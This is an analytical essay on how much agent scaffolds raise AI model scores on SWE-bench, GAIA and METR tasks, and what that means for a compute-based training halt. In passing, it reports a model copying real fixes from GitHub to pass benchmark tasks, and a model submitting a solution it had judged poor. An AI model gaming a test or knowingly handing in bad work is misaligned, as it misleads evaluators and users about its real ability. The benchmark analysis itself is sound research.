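Suppose a scaffold has a gain of 5 on some benchmark, and a developer trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the most the MIRI draft would allow. Inside the scaffold, that model scores like a bare model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a run the draft would ban. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the slowest rate in the estimates MIRI's researchers cite, a factor of 5 equals about a year and a half of progress. To keep scaffolded models from scoring higher than a bare model at the current cap, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, assuming the gain is the same at that size.

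The gain may well depend on model size. Davidson and colleagues estimated each gain at whatever scale the original researchers had used, and the draft's cap is nearly seventy times GPT-J's training compute. They note that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. The calculation also assumes that the developer can pay for 168 times the normal amount of inference, a cost that would rule out many uses.

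The estimate's relevance to regulation also depends on whether the benchmark represents the abilities the regulator cares about. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one test therefore doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with five times the compute.

The comparison with a bare model probably overstates the problem too. MIRI's drafters presumably chose their threshold knowing that people would run models inside scaffolds, so only later improvements loosen it. The useful figure would be the gain of next year's best scaffold over the best one available when the agreement took effect, and the 2023 survey has almost no such data.

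### Where the measure breaks down

For many agents, the gain has no meaningful value because a bare model cannot run a test suite or browse the web, however much compute went into training it, so *C′* does not exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing agent scaffolds with each other instead. This is a serious gap for a research ban, because a regulator would most want to measure the scaffolds that let a model do something new.

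The measure also gives larger values when scores rise slowly with training compute, because matching the same improvement then takes more compute. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and LATS raised the score by 39 points over a basic scaffold. If every 15 points takes ten times the compute, matching the gain from LATS would take 10<sup>39/15</sup>, or about 400, times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because they based the trend on only two models.

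They found a similar problem with chain of thought. The gain of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained for its size, so extra compute looked less useful than it was. When they repeated the estimate with other models, most gains fell to between 1.2 and 2. On one mathematics benchmark the estimate was 0.05 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points.

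Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does well, which inflates the figures. Gains may not multiply when developers combine techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too few studies to check.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with controlled experiments on methods of training models, not on scaffolds. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They also found that a gain can depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

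The evidence on combining gains is thinner for scaffolds and points the other way. Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain of about 4 on HotpotQA for ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions. They had expected its gain to overlap heavily with that of LATS, but they estimated a combined gain of about 1,850, slightly more than 4 × 400. However, the combined estimate uses the same uncertain line as the figure of 400.

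Later work has mostly applied the measure to training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that training a model to reason at length before it answers is worth roughly ten times the pre-training compute, with a range of 1 to 100 times. Epoch fitted a curve of benchmark score against compute for a family of models and read off the compute that matched the reasoning model's score. It cautions that a very large gain can imply a training run that is impossible because there isn't enough data.

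Lifland and colleagues came closest to estimating how much one fixed model improves as people invent new enhancements, which is the question that matters for a halt. They combined the gains from the five kinds of enhancement, discounting for overlap by counting the largest in full and raising each smaller one to a lower power. The total grew about tenfold a year, or between fourfold and fortyfold under other plausible discounts. They describe much of this as guesswork and ask readers not to take the figure too seriously. They also conclude that the measure has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommend that future work track raw performance.

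### Frozen models after a halt

The SaferAI work began with leaked and openly released models, which nobody can recall and which keep improving as people build better software around them. If training were halted, all existing models would similarly keep improving through better software, and each scaffold improvement would apply to every copy of a model at once. If the tenfold trend were right and continued, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would perform after one year like a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without new enhancements.

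Raw scores for GPT-3.5 support the general idea without relying on compute-equivalent gain. The model solved 48.1 per cent of HumanEval alone, 56.9 per cent with ReAct (October 2022), 68.1 per cent with Reflexion (March 2023) and 86.9 per cent with LATS (October 2023). Part of the rise came from using more computation at inference. Reflexion, which has the model review its failures, uses roughly 30 times the computation of a single answer.

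The usual reply is that scaffold work has brought small gains compared with waiting for the next model. GPT-4 came out seven months before LATS and averaged 79 per cent across the four papers with no scaffold. In newer results on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software bugs, Guo and colleagues report that one scaffold went from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent when its model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4. Scores with different scaffolds ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 for Opus 4 and 4.5. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), a test of agents that run physics simulations of materials, found that a full scaffold helped most where scores started low. People who make this argument also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, which put a lot of work into its own scaffold and, they say, gained less than it would have by waiting six months.

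This is good advice for a company choosing where to spend its engineers' time. It is a weaker argument for leaving scaffolds out of a research ban, because no new model would arrive to make scaffold work obsolete, and engineers who now wait for the next release would have more reason to improve the scaffold. A scaffold's advantage might also last longer if models stopped growing, since in experiments by Gai and colleagues, models of the same size as the original fell short of the original with its scaffold.

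The reply is more persuasive about how much a frozen model could improve. Lifland and colleagues think that no enhancement could make the 2019 model GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, so each model probably has a limit. Nobody knows where that limit is for current models, partly because researchers move to newer ones before they run out of ideas for improving the old models. A regulator could start collecting evidence now by keeping one model unchanged and testing each year's best scaffolds on it with a fixed inference budget.

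## Coding agents on SWE-bench, 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. An AI system receives one report or request and the project's code, edits the code, and solves the task if the edited code passes the tests for the original human change. In *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

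Since then, many teams have run the same models inside different scaffolds on these tasks, which gives some idea of how much a scaffold adds to a given model. The evidence is messy, partly because the benchmark has several versions whose scores are not comparable. SWE-bench Lite has 300 self-contained bug fixes, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. SWE-bench Pro, a successor, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and many of its fixes span several files.

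### Three ways to build a coding agent

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, started from the observation that human programmers work better with a good code editor than with a bare command line, and guessed that models would too. They kept the model fixed, mostly GPT-4 Turbo, and added a few purpose-built commands to the ordinary Linux command line. A run goes like this:

1. The model receives the bug report, instructions and a worked example. On each turn it writes a short thought and one command.
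2. To find the right code, it uses search commands that return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold returns none and suggests a narrower search.
3. It opens a file and sees 100 numbered lines, with a note of how many lines lie above and below. It can scroll or jump to a line.
4. To make a change, it gives a first line, a last line and the replacement text. The scaffold checks the syntax. If the edit would break it, the scaffold discards the edit and returns the error. Otherwise it displays the new version of the passage.
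5. The scaffold shortens every output except the last five to a single line, so that old file contents don't fill the model's input.
6. The run ends when the model submits its work or has spent $4.

Yang and colleagues then removed or changed these features one at a time and ran each version on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No worked example | 16.3 |
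| No search commands | 15.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0 |
| All old outputs kept in full | 15.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0 |
| Ordinary command line only, no worked example | 7.3 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a command-line utility that handles multi-line changes badly, and neither method showed it the result. Search commands modelled on those in human editors, which step through matches one by one, did worse than no search commands, because the model looked at every match until it ran out of budget or context. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since a drop of 1.7 points is only five tasks out of 300.

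Yang and colleagues report a total gain of 10.7 points for SWE-agent over a command-line agent that had no worked example. When both agents have a worked example, the gain is 7.0 points, which is still 64 per cent more tasks solved. The changes behind this gain leave the weights alone, so all of them would be allowed under the training test. They also raised inference costs only slightly, from an average of $1.46 per solved task with the ordinary command line to $1.67 with SWE-agent.

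In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) doubted that the model needed to choose its own actions. They noted that an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, and that an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Their scaffold puts every bug through the same three phases.

In its first phase, Agentless locates the fault. It gives the model a list of the project's files, and the model selects those most likely to contain the fault. A text-similarity search adds more candidates. Agentless keeps three files and shows the model only the headings of their functions and classes. The model selects the relevant ones, and Agentless then gives it their full code so that it can identify the places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times to get four sets of edit locations.

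The second phase is repair. For each of the four sets, the model writes ten possible fixes, each with a passage to find and its replacement. In the third phase, Agentless checks the 40 candidates. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and Agentless runs them on the original code, drops any that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common one. It runs the project's existing tests on every candidate, keeps the candidates that break the fewest, and then runs the new test on them. If several candidates remain, it submits the one the model wrote most often.

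With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0 per cent of SWE-bench Lite at an average of $0.70 per task, the best result of any open-source system at the time. In figures collected by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 38.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless and 23.2 per cent with SWE-agent. Agentless gives the model much less freedom, but it selects its answer from 40 attempts. Its checks on those attempts are imperfect. It produced a reproduction test for 213 of the 300 Lite tasks, and only 94 of those tests passed on the human programmers' fix.

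Agentless has no open-ended loop, and the model never chooses its next action. A strict definition of a scaffold that requires a loop would therefore exclude it, even though it improved GPT-4o's results more than SWE-agent did.

The SWE-agent team later built mini-SWE-agent, which keeps the loop but removes almost everything else. The model's only tool is the command line, with no separate file viewer, edit command or search command. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), a programmer's account of the code, puts the core loop at 100 lines. The model writes each command in ordinary text instead of a formatted tool call. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished, and the history simply grows. Each command runs on its own, so changing folders in one command has no effect on the next.

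mini-SWE-agent is very close to the command-line agent that scored 11.0 per cent in the 2024 experiments. According to its documentation, version 2.3.0 scores over 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with a recent model. Its developers write of SWE-agent's special tools and interfaces that "a lot of this is not needed at all" because models have become more capable. SWE-bench now has a leaderboard, Bash Only, that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent so that differences in score come from the models.

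### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six scaffolds

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has been run with more published scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified than any other model. Guo and colleagues list its scores as 33.6 per cent with SWE-agent, 49.0 with a later variant of SWE-agent that has different tools, 50.8 with Agentless, 51.8 with AutoCodeRover, 53.0 with OpenHands and 53.6 with PatchPilot. The lowest and highest scores differ by 100 of the 500 tasks.

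*PatchPilot* (2025) describes a system that follows a fixed order like Agentless but can revise its work. The model first writes a script that triggers the bug and uses the script's output to find the faulty code. It then plans and writes candidate fixes, and revises the best one after seeing which tests failed. The paper measures how much these parts contribute on SWE-bench Lite, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. A basic version that located the fault, wrote fixes and took a majority vote solved 32.7 per cent of the tasks. Better locating and planning raised that to 38.7. Checking candidates against the bug script alone lowered it to 37.0, apparently because some candidates fixed the reported bug but broke something else. Adding the project's existing tests to the check raised it to 41.7, and revising failed candidates raised it to 45.3.

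That is a gain of 12.6 points by a single team with a fixed model, so it is cleaner evidence than the 20-point range, which also includes a change of model. The SWE-agent result dates from June 2024, while the other entries that specify a version are for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October. Without the June result, the range is 49.0 to 53.6, or 4.6 points.

This weakens the contrast with the narrower range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. The newer range is 4.4 points wide, almost the same width as the older one without the June result. It also mixes two models. Opus 4 scored 73.2 in the later variant of SWE-agent, while Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 in OpenHands.

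Opus 4 scored 67.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, 5.6 points less than in the SWE-agent variant. Opus 4.5's results in the two open-source scaffolds differ by four tasks, though Anthropic reports 80.9 per cent with its own scaffold. How long the model reasons before it acts can matter more than the choice of open-source scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 dropped from 76.8 to 74.4 per cent on a medium reasoning setting. Guo and colleagues caution that their table collects public results and is not a controlled experiment.

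### Why the advantage might shrink

Elaborate scaffolds will probably help less as models improve. Many of SWE-agent's features compensated for mistakes that GPT-4 Turbo made often. In just over half of its runs on the full benchmark, the model made at least one edit that failed the syntax check. An edit attempt had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2 per cent. A model that writes valid code the first time gets little from a syntax check. Newer models can also read much longer inputs, so they need less help choosing which hundred lines to read.

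Training on agent sessions can have the same effect. A model that has practised enough has probably learned to run the tests before submitting, so a scaffold that forces this step adds nothing. The ability has then moved from the scaffold into the weights, and a rule based on the training test would cover work it previously missed.

The PatchPilot paper reports that adding summaries of the relevant functions to the model's input improved results with GPT-4o but not with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. The paper suggests that the stronger models could work out what the functions did by themselves.

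The basic loop will not become redundant this way, because a model cannot run tests on its own. Stronger models might also make better use of a richer scaffold, such as one that runs several attempts in parallel and compares them.

Comparing scaffolds on the same model is a fairer check than the two ranges. For several models, the table below compares mini-SWE-agent with the scaffold the developer used in its own announcement. Guo and colleagues collected the scores, which are for SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the gap between the two scores as a share of the tasks the model failed in mini-SWE-agent.

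| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Developer's scaffold (%) | Gap (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 | 2.0 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 80.0 | 7.2 | 26% |

Across the three Claude models, listed in order of release, the gap in points shrinks by more than half. But a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. As a share of the remaining failures, the advantage of Anthropic's scaffold hardly changes, and with the medium reasoning score for Opus 4.5 it would be 25 per cent, the highest of the three. Google's and OpenAI's results point in different directions. Some of each gap may come from extra computation, because reasoning settings and the number of attempts differ between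 the columns and the three developers have not published these scaffolds in full.

Faulty tasks make the trend even less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark reports that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 tasks or 16 per cent of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no system could fairly pass any of these 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the share of fixable failures that Anthropic's scaffold removed would have risen from 35 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 per cent for Opus 4.5. That assumption is too strong, because a flawed test can still accept some correct fixes. But the same five rows are compatible with a shrinking, steady or growing advantage, depending on what counts as room for improvement.

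The results on SWE-bench Verified can't settle whether scaffolds are becoming less important. A proper test would run several generations of models in the same scaffolds, with the same reasoning settings and budget, on correctly graded tasks that are hard enough for the newest model. SWE-agent tests its own features in controlled experiments, but only on one generation of models.

### SWE-bench Pro and its faults

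On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the choice of scaffold made a larger difference to Claude Opus 4.5. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved 45.9 per cent of tasks in the SEAL leaderboard's standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The paper argues that scaffolds often matter more than models. The 9.5-point gain was larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. It equals 18 per cent of the tasks that Opus 4.5 failed in that scaffold, the same share as on SWE-bench Verified, where the gap in points was less than half as large. The match may be a coincidence, since the scaffolds were different, but it fits the idea that gaps look small on Verified because the scores are high.

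Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. SWE-bench Pro also had serious faults. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, cite an OpenAI estimate from July 2026 that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. They reviewed all 731 tasks, using AI agents to flag problems and 23 software engineers to rule on the flags. They discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, together about two-thirds of the benchmark, though more than 200 of the repairs changed only the files that run the grading.

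In 141 of the faulty tasks, the tests checked something the instructions never mentioned. One task asked for a tool to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder name if an application's own name was unreadable. In two of the test runs, the system followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the human programmer's code removed the ".app" ending. Once Dan and colleagues added that detail to the instructions, all five systems they ran on the task solved it.

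Faults like this make scaffolds look more alike, because no scaffold can help a model guess an unstated requirement. Another fault can make them look more different. The projects are public, so an agent with internet access can look up the real fix. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the site, it passed only 237 of those. The other 114 tasks are almost 16 per cent of the benchmark, more than Claude Code's 9.5-point advantage. There is no evidence that Opus 4.5 copied fixes in either scaffold, but if one of them gave it easier access to the web or to the project's later history, some of the difference would come from cheating.

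### Three open models in three scaffolds

Dan and colleagues also ran the most careful comparison of scaffolds on these benchmarks so far. They used the 642 tasks that survived the review and blocked all internet access except to the model. They tested three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, each at its highest reasoning setting. Each model attempted every task once in each of three scaffolds, for a total of 5,778 runs of up to 50 minutes each. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds in the version they used. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, are larger. They add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and do not have the 30-second limit.

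| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold made little difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of the six pairwise comparisons between scaffolds for these models was statistically significant, a 1.7-point difference for Kimi K3, and with six comparisons that could easily be chance. Inkling, the weakest model, was the most sensitive to the scaffold, with a spread of 7.5 points. This fits the view that scaffolds matter less as models improve, but it doesn't show that weaker models need more elaborate scaffolds, since Inkling did better with mini-SWE-agent's single tool than with Pi's larger set.

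Dan and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in whether a run solved its task each factor explained. The task explained 32 per cent, because some tasks were hard for every combination of model and scaffold. The model explained 2.7 per cent, the scaffold 0.3 per cent, and the fit between particular models and scaffolds 0.4 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent was variation between individual runs that none of these factors explained.

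Scaffolds matter more than the 0.3 per cent of variance they explain suggests. Averaged over the three models, the scaffolds scored 94.3, 92.2 and 95.2 per cent, a range of three points. Explained variance is always small when each run either passes or fails and most of the uncertainty is about which tasks will pass. SWE-agent's 2024 advantage over the ordinary command line meant solving 64 per cent more tasks, but it explains only about 1 per cent of the variance.

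The model explained about nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold did. Most of the model's share comes from Inkling, which averaged about eight points below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Those two were less than a point apart, and in a study of them alone, the model would have explained under 0.1 per cent. With only one run per combination, the study also can't separate luck from cases where a scaffold helps on some tasks and hurts on others, both of which are part of the 65 per cent.

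The choice of scaffold affected token use more than success rate. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, where its success rate was 1.5 points lower. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore solve up to twice as many tasks with Kimi K3 by switching from mini-SWE-agent to Pi, though the real gain is probably smaller because servers reuse some computation between calls. The saving depends on the model, since GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds.

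Lower cost also counts under the effect test. Cheaper runs would matter more during a halt than they do now, because developers could not respond to a chip shortage by training a more efficient model. A regulator who judged scaffolds only by success rates would conclude from this evidence that Pi and mini-SWE-agent were interchangeable for Kimi K3, and would miss that one uses half as many tokens as the other.

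The study provides the least evidence on the case that worries advocates of a halt, in which a better scaffold lets a model do something it could not do before. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved over 95 per cent of these tasks in every scaffold, so a better one could add almost nothing. The strongest models are even closer to the limit, with Claude Opus 5 solving 99.4 per cent in Claude Code. Dan and colleagues ran most of the Claude and GPT models only in their developers' own scaffolds, so those scores can't show how much the scaffold contributed. On 51 especially hard tasks that they selected, the number solved varied by scaffold from 21 to 32 for Inkling, 43 to 44 for GLM-5.3, and 41 to 45 for Kimi K3.

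## The same model in different scaffolds: controlled tests

Controlled tests change the scaffold and keep the model, the tasks and the limits the same. Most published SWE-bench scores don't come from such tests. Two controlled tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved scores far more than changing the model did. METR found that Claude Code and Codex, which their makers have tuned for their own models, did no better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds.

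If the first result holds generally, a research ban with an effect test would have to cover a lot of scaffold work. If the second does, good scaffolds are largely interchangeable and there is much less to restrict.

### Splitting the variation between model and scaffold

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength on long tasks, which need many tool calls and some recovery from errors. Drawing on control engineering, they argue that because the model receives only what the scaffold puts in its input, the scaffold governs whether a run keeps moving towards its goal, how quickly relevant information drops out of the input, and how many steps pass before an error is reported to the model. A better model makes fewer errors, but on this account the scaffold still governs what happens after each one.

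This argument is persuasive for a scaffold that hides errors. It is weaker for an ordinary loop, which returns each error message at the next step, because a better model will also use the message better.

To test the claim, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds, or 1,800 runs in total. The *minimal* scaffold keeps every past step in the input, describes all its tools at length and never retries a failed tool call. The *improved* scaffold summarises older steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries temporary failures up to three times. The *full* scaffold also checks the work after each step, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier saved state. The scores are averages of the two runs.

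| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching scaffolds changes GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each, while switching models within one scaffold changes the score by only 2.5 to 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two influences by their variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. The total splits exactly into three parts:

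variance of all scores = variance of the model averages + variance of the scaffold averages + interaction

The interaction is the part that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. Measuring it takes at least two models and two scaffolds. With GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in the minimal and full scaffolds, the calculation goes like this:

1. The four scores are 52.5, 65.5, 55.0 and 63.5, and their mean is 59.125.
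2. The two models average 59.0 and 59.25. Each is 0.125 from the mean, so the model part is 0.125<sup>2</sup>, or 0.02.
3. The two scaffolds average 53.75 and 64.5. Each is 5.375 from the mean, so the scaffold part is 5.375<sup>2</sup>, or 28.89.
4. If the two effects simply added up, GLM-5.1 would score 59.0 + 53.75 − 59.125 = 53.625 in the minimal scaffold. It actually scored 52.5, which is 1.125 lower. The other three scores miss their predictions by the same distance, so the interaction is 1.125<sup>2</sup>, or 1.27.
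5. The parts add up to about 30.2, and the scaffold accounts for 96 per cent of that.

The interaction between model and scaffold is only 4 per cent of the total, but it changes which model scores higher. GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold, and GLM-5.1 leads by 2 points in the full one.

Across the whole grid, the variance between scaffolds for a given model averages 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance between models in a given scaffold (2.37). When two models are compared in two scaffolds, their order reverses from one scaffold to the other in six of the nine possible cases.

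The behavior recorded in the logs may explain why the scaffolds differ. In the minimal scaffold, a model often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings, or broke something else while repairing the bug. The improved scaffold kept the model more focused. The full scaffold detected when apparent progress wasn't real, such as when an edit had failed or a test command had run no tests.

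The ratio depends heavily on the design, however. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4), which keeps the variance between models small. They also designed the scaffolds to differ, and the minimal one lacks features that most working products have. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. They say they don't expect 7.8 to hold everywhere.

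All three scaffolds also seem to perform poorly. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5 per cent of the tasks in the best of them, while the older GPT-5.2 solved 72.8 per cent of the full 500-task benchmark in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. The 100 tasks have roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment's limits of 50 steps per run and 4,096 output tokens per model call might explain it. Some of the measured gain may come from handling those limits better.

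The two runs of each combination agree unusually well, differing by at most one task in 100 in all nine cells. If just ten of the tasks had a 50% chance of success, a match this close in every cell would happen about once in 500 experiments. Either almost every task had a fixed outcome for a given model and scaffold, or the runs were not fully independent. Either way, the second run adds little information. The reversals in the ranking could be chance, since a gap of two or three points between models is only two or three tasks. The scaffold effect is more credible because all three models improved at both steps.

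### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR tests agents on tasks that human experts have also attempted or whose length METR has estimated. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, and people often object that commercial coding products would do better. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this claim with two models.

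| Scaffold | How it works | Model in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (METR) | One agent acts, reads the result, and acts again | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A simple loop whose agent can start helper agents to search code or plan | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Triframe (METR) | Before each action, one copy of the model advises, several propose actions, and several rate the proposals; the scaffold runs only the best-rated action | GPT-5 |
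| Codex (OpenAI) | A simple loop with a more sophisticated file-editing tool | GPT-5 |

Claude Code and Codex also have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Jurkovic added retries for calls that timed out and messages telling the agent how much of its token budget was left. He then read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than METR's, and rescored some correct answers that the grading code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

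METR uses bootstrapping to judge whether a gap could be chance. It resamples its data at random many times and recalculates the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, which somewhat favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Token limits might have affected the results. Jurkovic had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, in every scaffold. The results for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so he repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

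The transcripts showed some habits that suit a product with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although nobody was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan, but submitted it anyway. On a task that limited queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

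Jurkovic lists several limitations. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though he doubts it would more than double the time horizon. METR's versions of the two products were still rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. His view that scaffolds make little difference to other recent models is an extrapolation.

This agrees with METR's earlier tests. METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, and later with Opus 4, and saw no major improvement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and estimated less than an hour in Codex. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

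METR's test could still miss a useful improvement. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both scaffolds alike, so a comparison between them is more precise than the interval suggests. But time horizons respond strongly to small changes in success rate. Given the model's 80 per cent time horizon of about 30 minutes, and assuming success falls smoothly with the logarithm of task length, a ten-point gain on tasks near the 50 per cent mark would make the horizon about 1.6 times as long, and a gain of about 14 points would double it. Jurkovic's conclusion that the commercial scaffolds don't make a huge difference is therefore compatible with gains as large as some of those in the grid above.

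### General-assistant questions

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses and design of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data, so the hypotheses could not be chosen to fit the results. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each combination. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

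The first scaffold was the standard ReAct loop. In the second, *planner-then-executor*, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh input. In the third, *planner-actor-rater*, the model split up the task, performed the parts, and reviewed progress in three separate roles.

The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56 per cent of them correctly in ReAct and 84 per cent with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. That excludes runs that an error in Anthropic's interface spoiled, most of them in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points.

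Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the spoiled runs left out, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 depended little on the scaffold at either level, with gaps of 4 and 6 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had gaps of 6 and 17. The data don't support a simple rule that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve, at least when a model still gets hard questions wrong.

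Contrary to the registered plan, ReAct had different tools from the two planning scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct therefore measures the loop and the tools together. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and in the statistical model they helped Opus by nearly the same amount relative to ReAct. The 28 points could come from planning, better tools, or both.

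Haiku's results are cleaner evidence that the loop itself can affect scores. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 22.6 per cent in planner-then-executor, clearly below its scores in the other two scaffolds, one of which had the same tools. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs. A separate planning step may help more in that setting than when a model can reason at length before acting, but the experiment did not test this.

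### How often scaffolds agree about models

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs models on nine agent benchmarks, has produced some of the largest gaps between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report that, on its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of tasks in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. SWE-agent was built for this kind of task, so these gaps mainly show the advantage a specialised scaffold can have over a generalist one.

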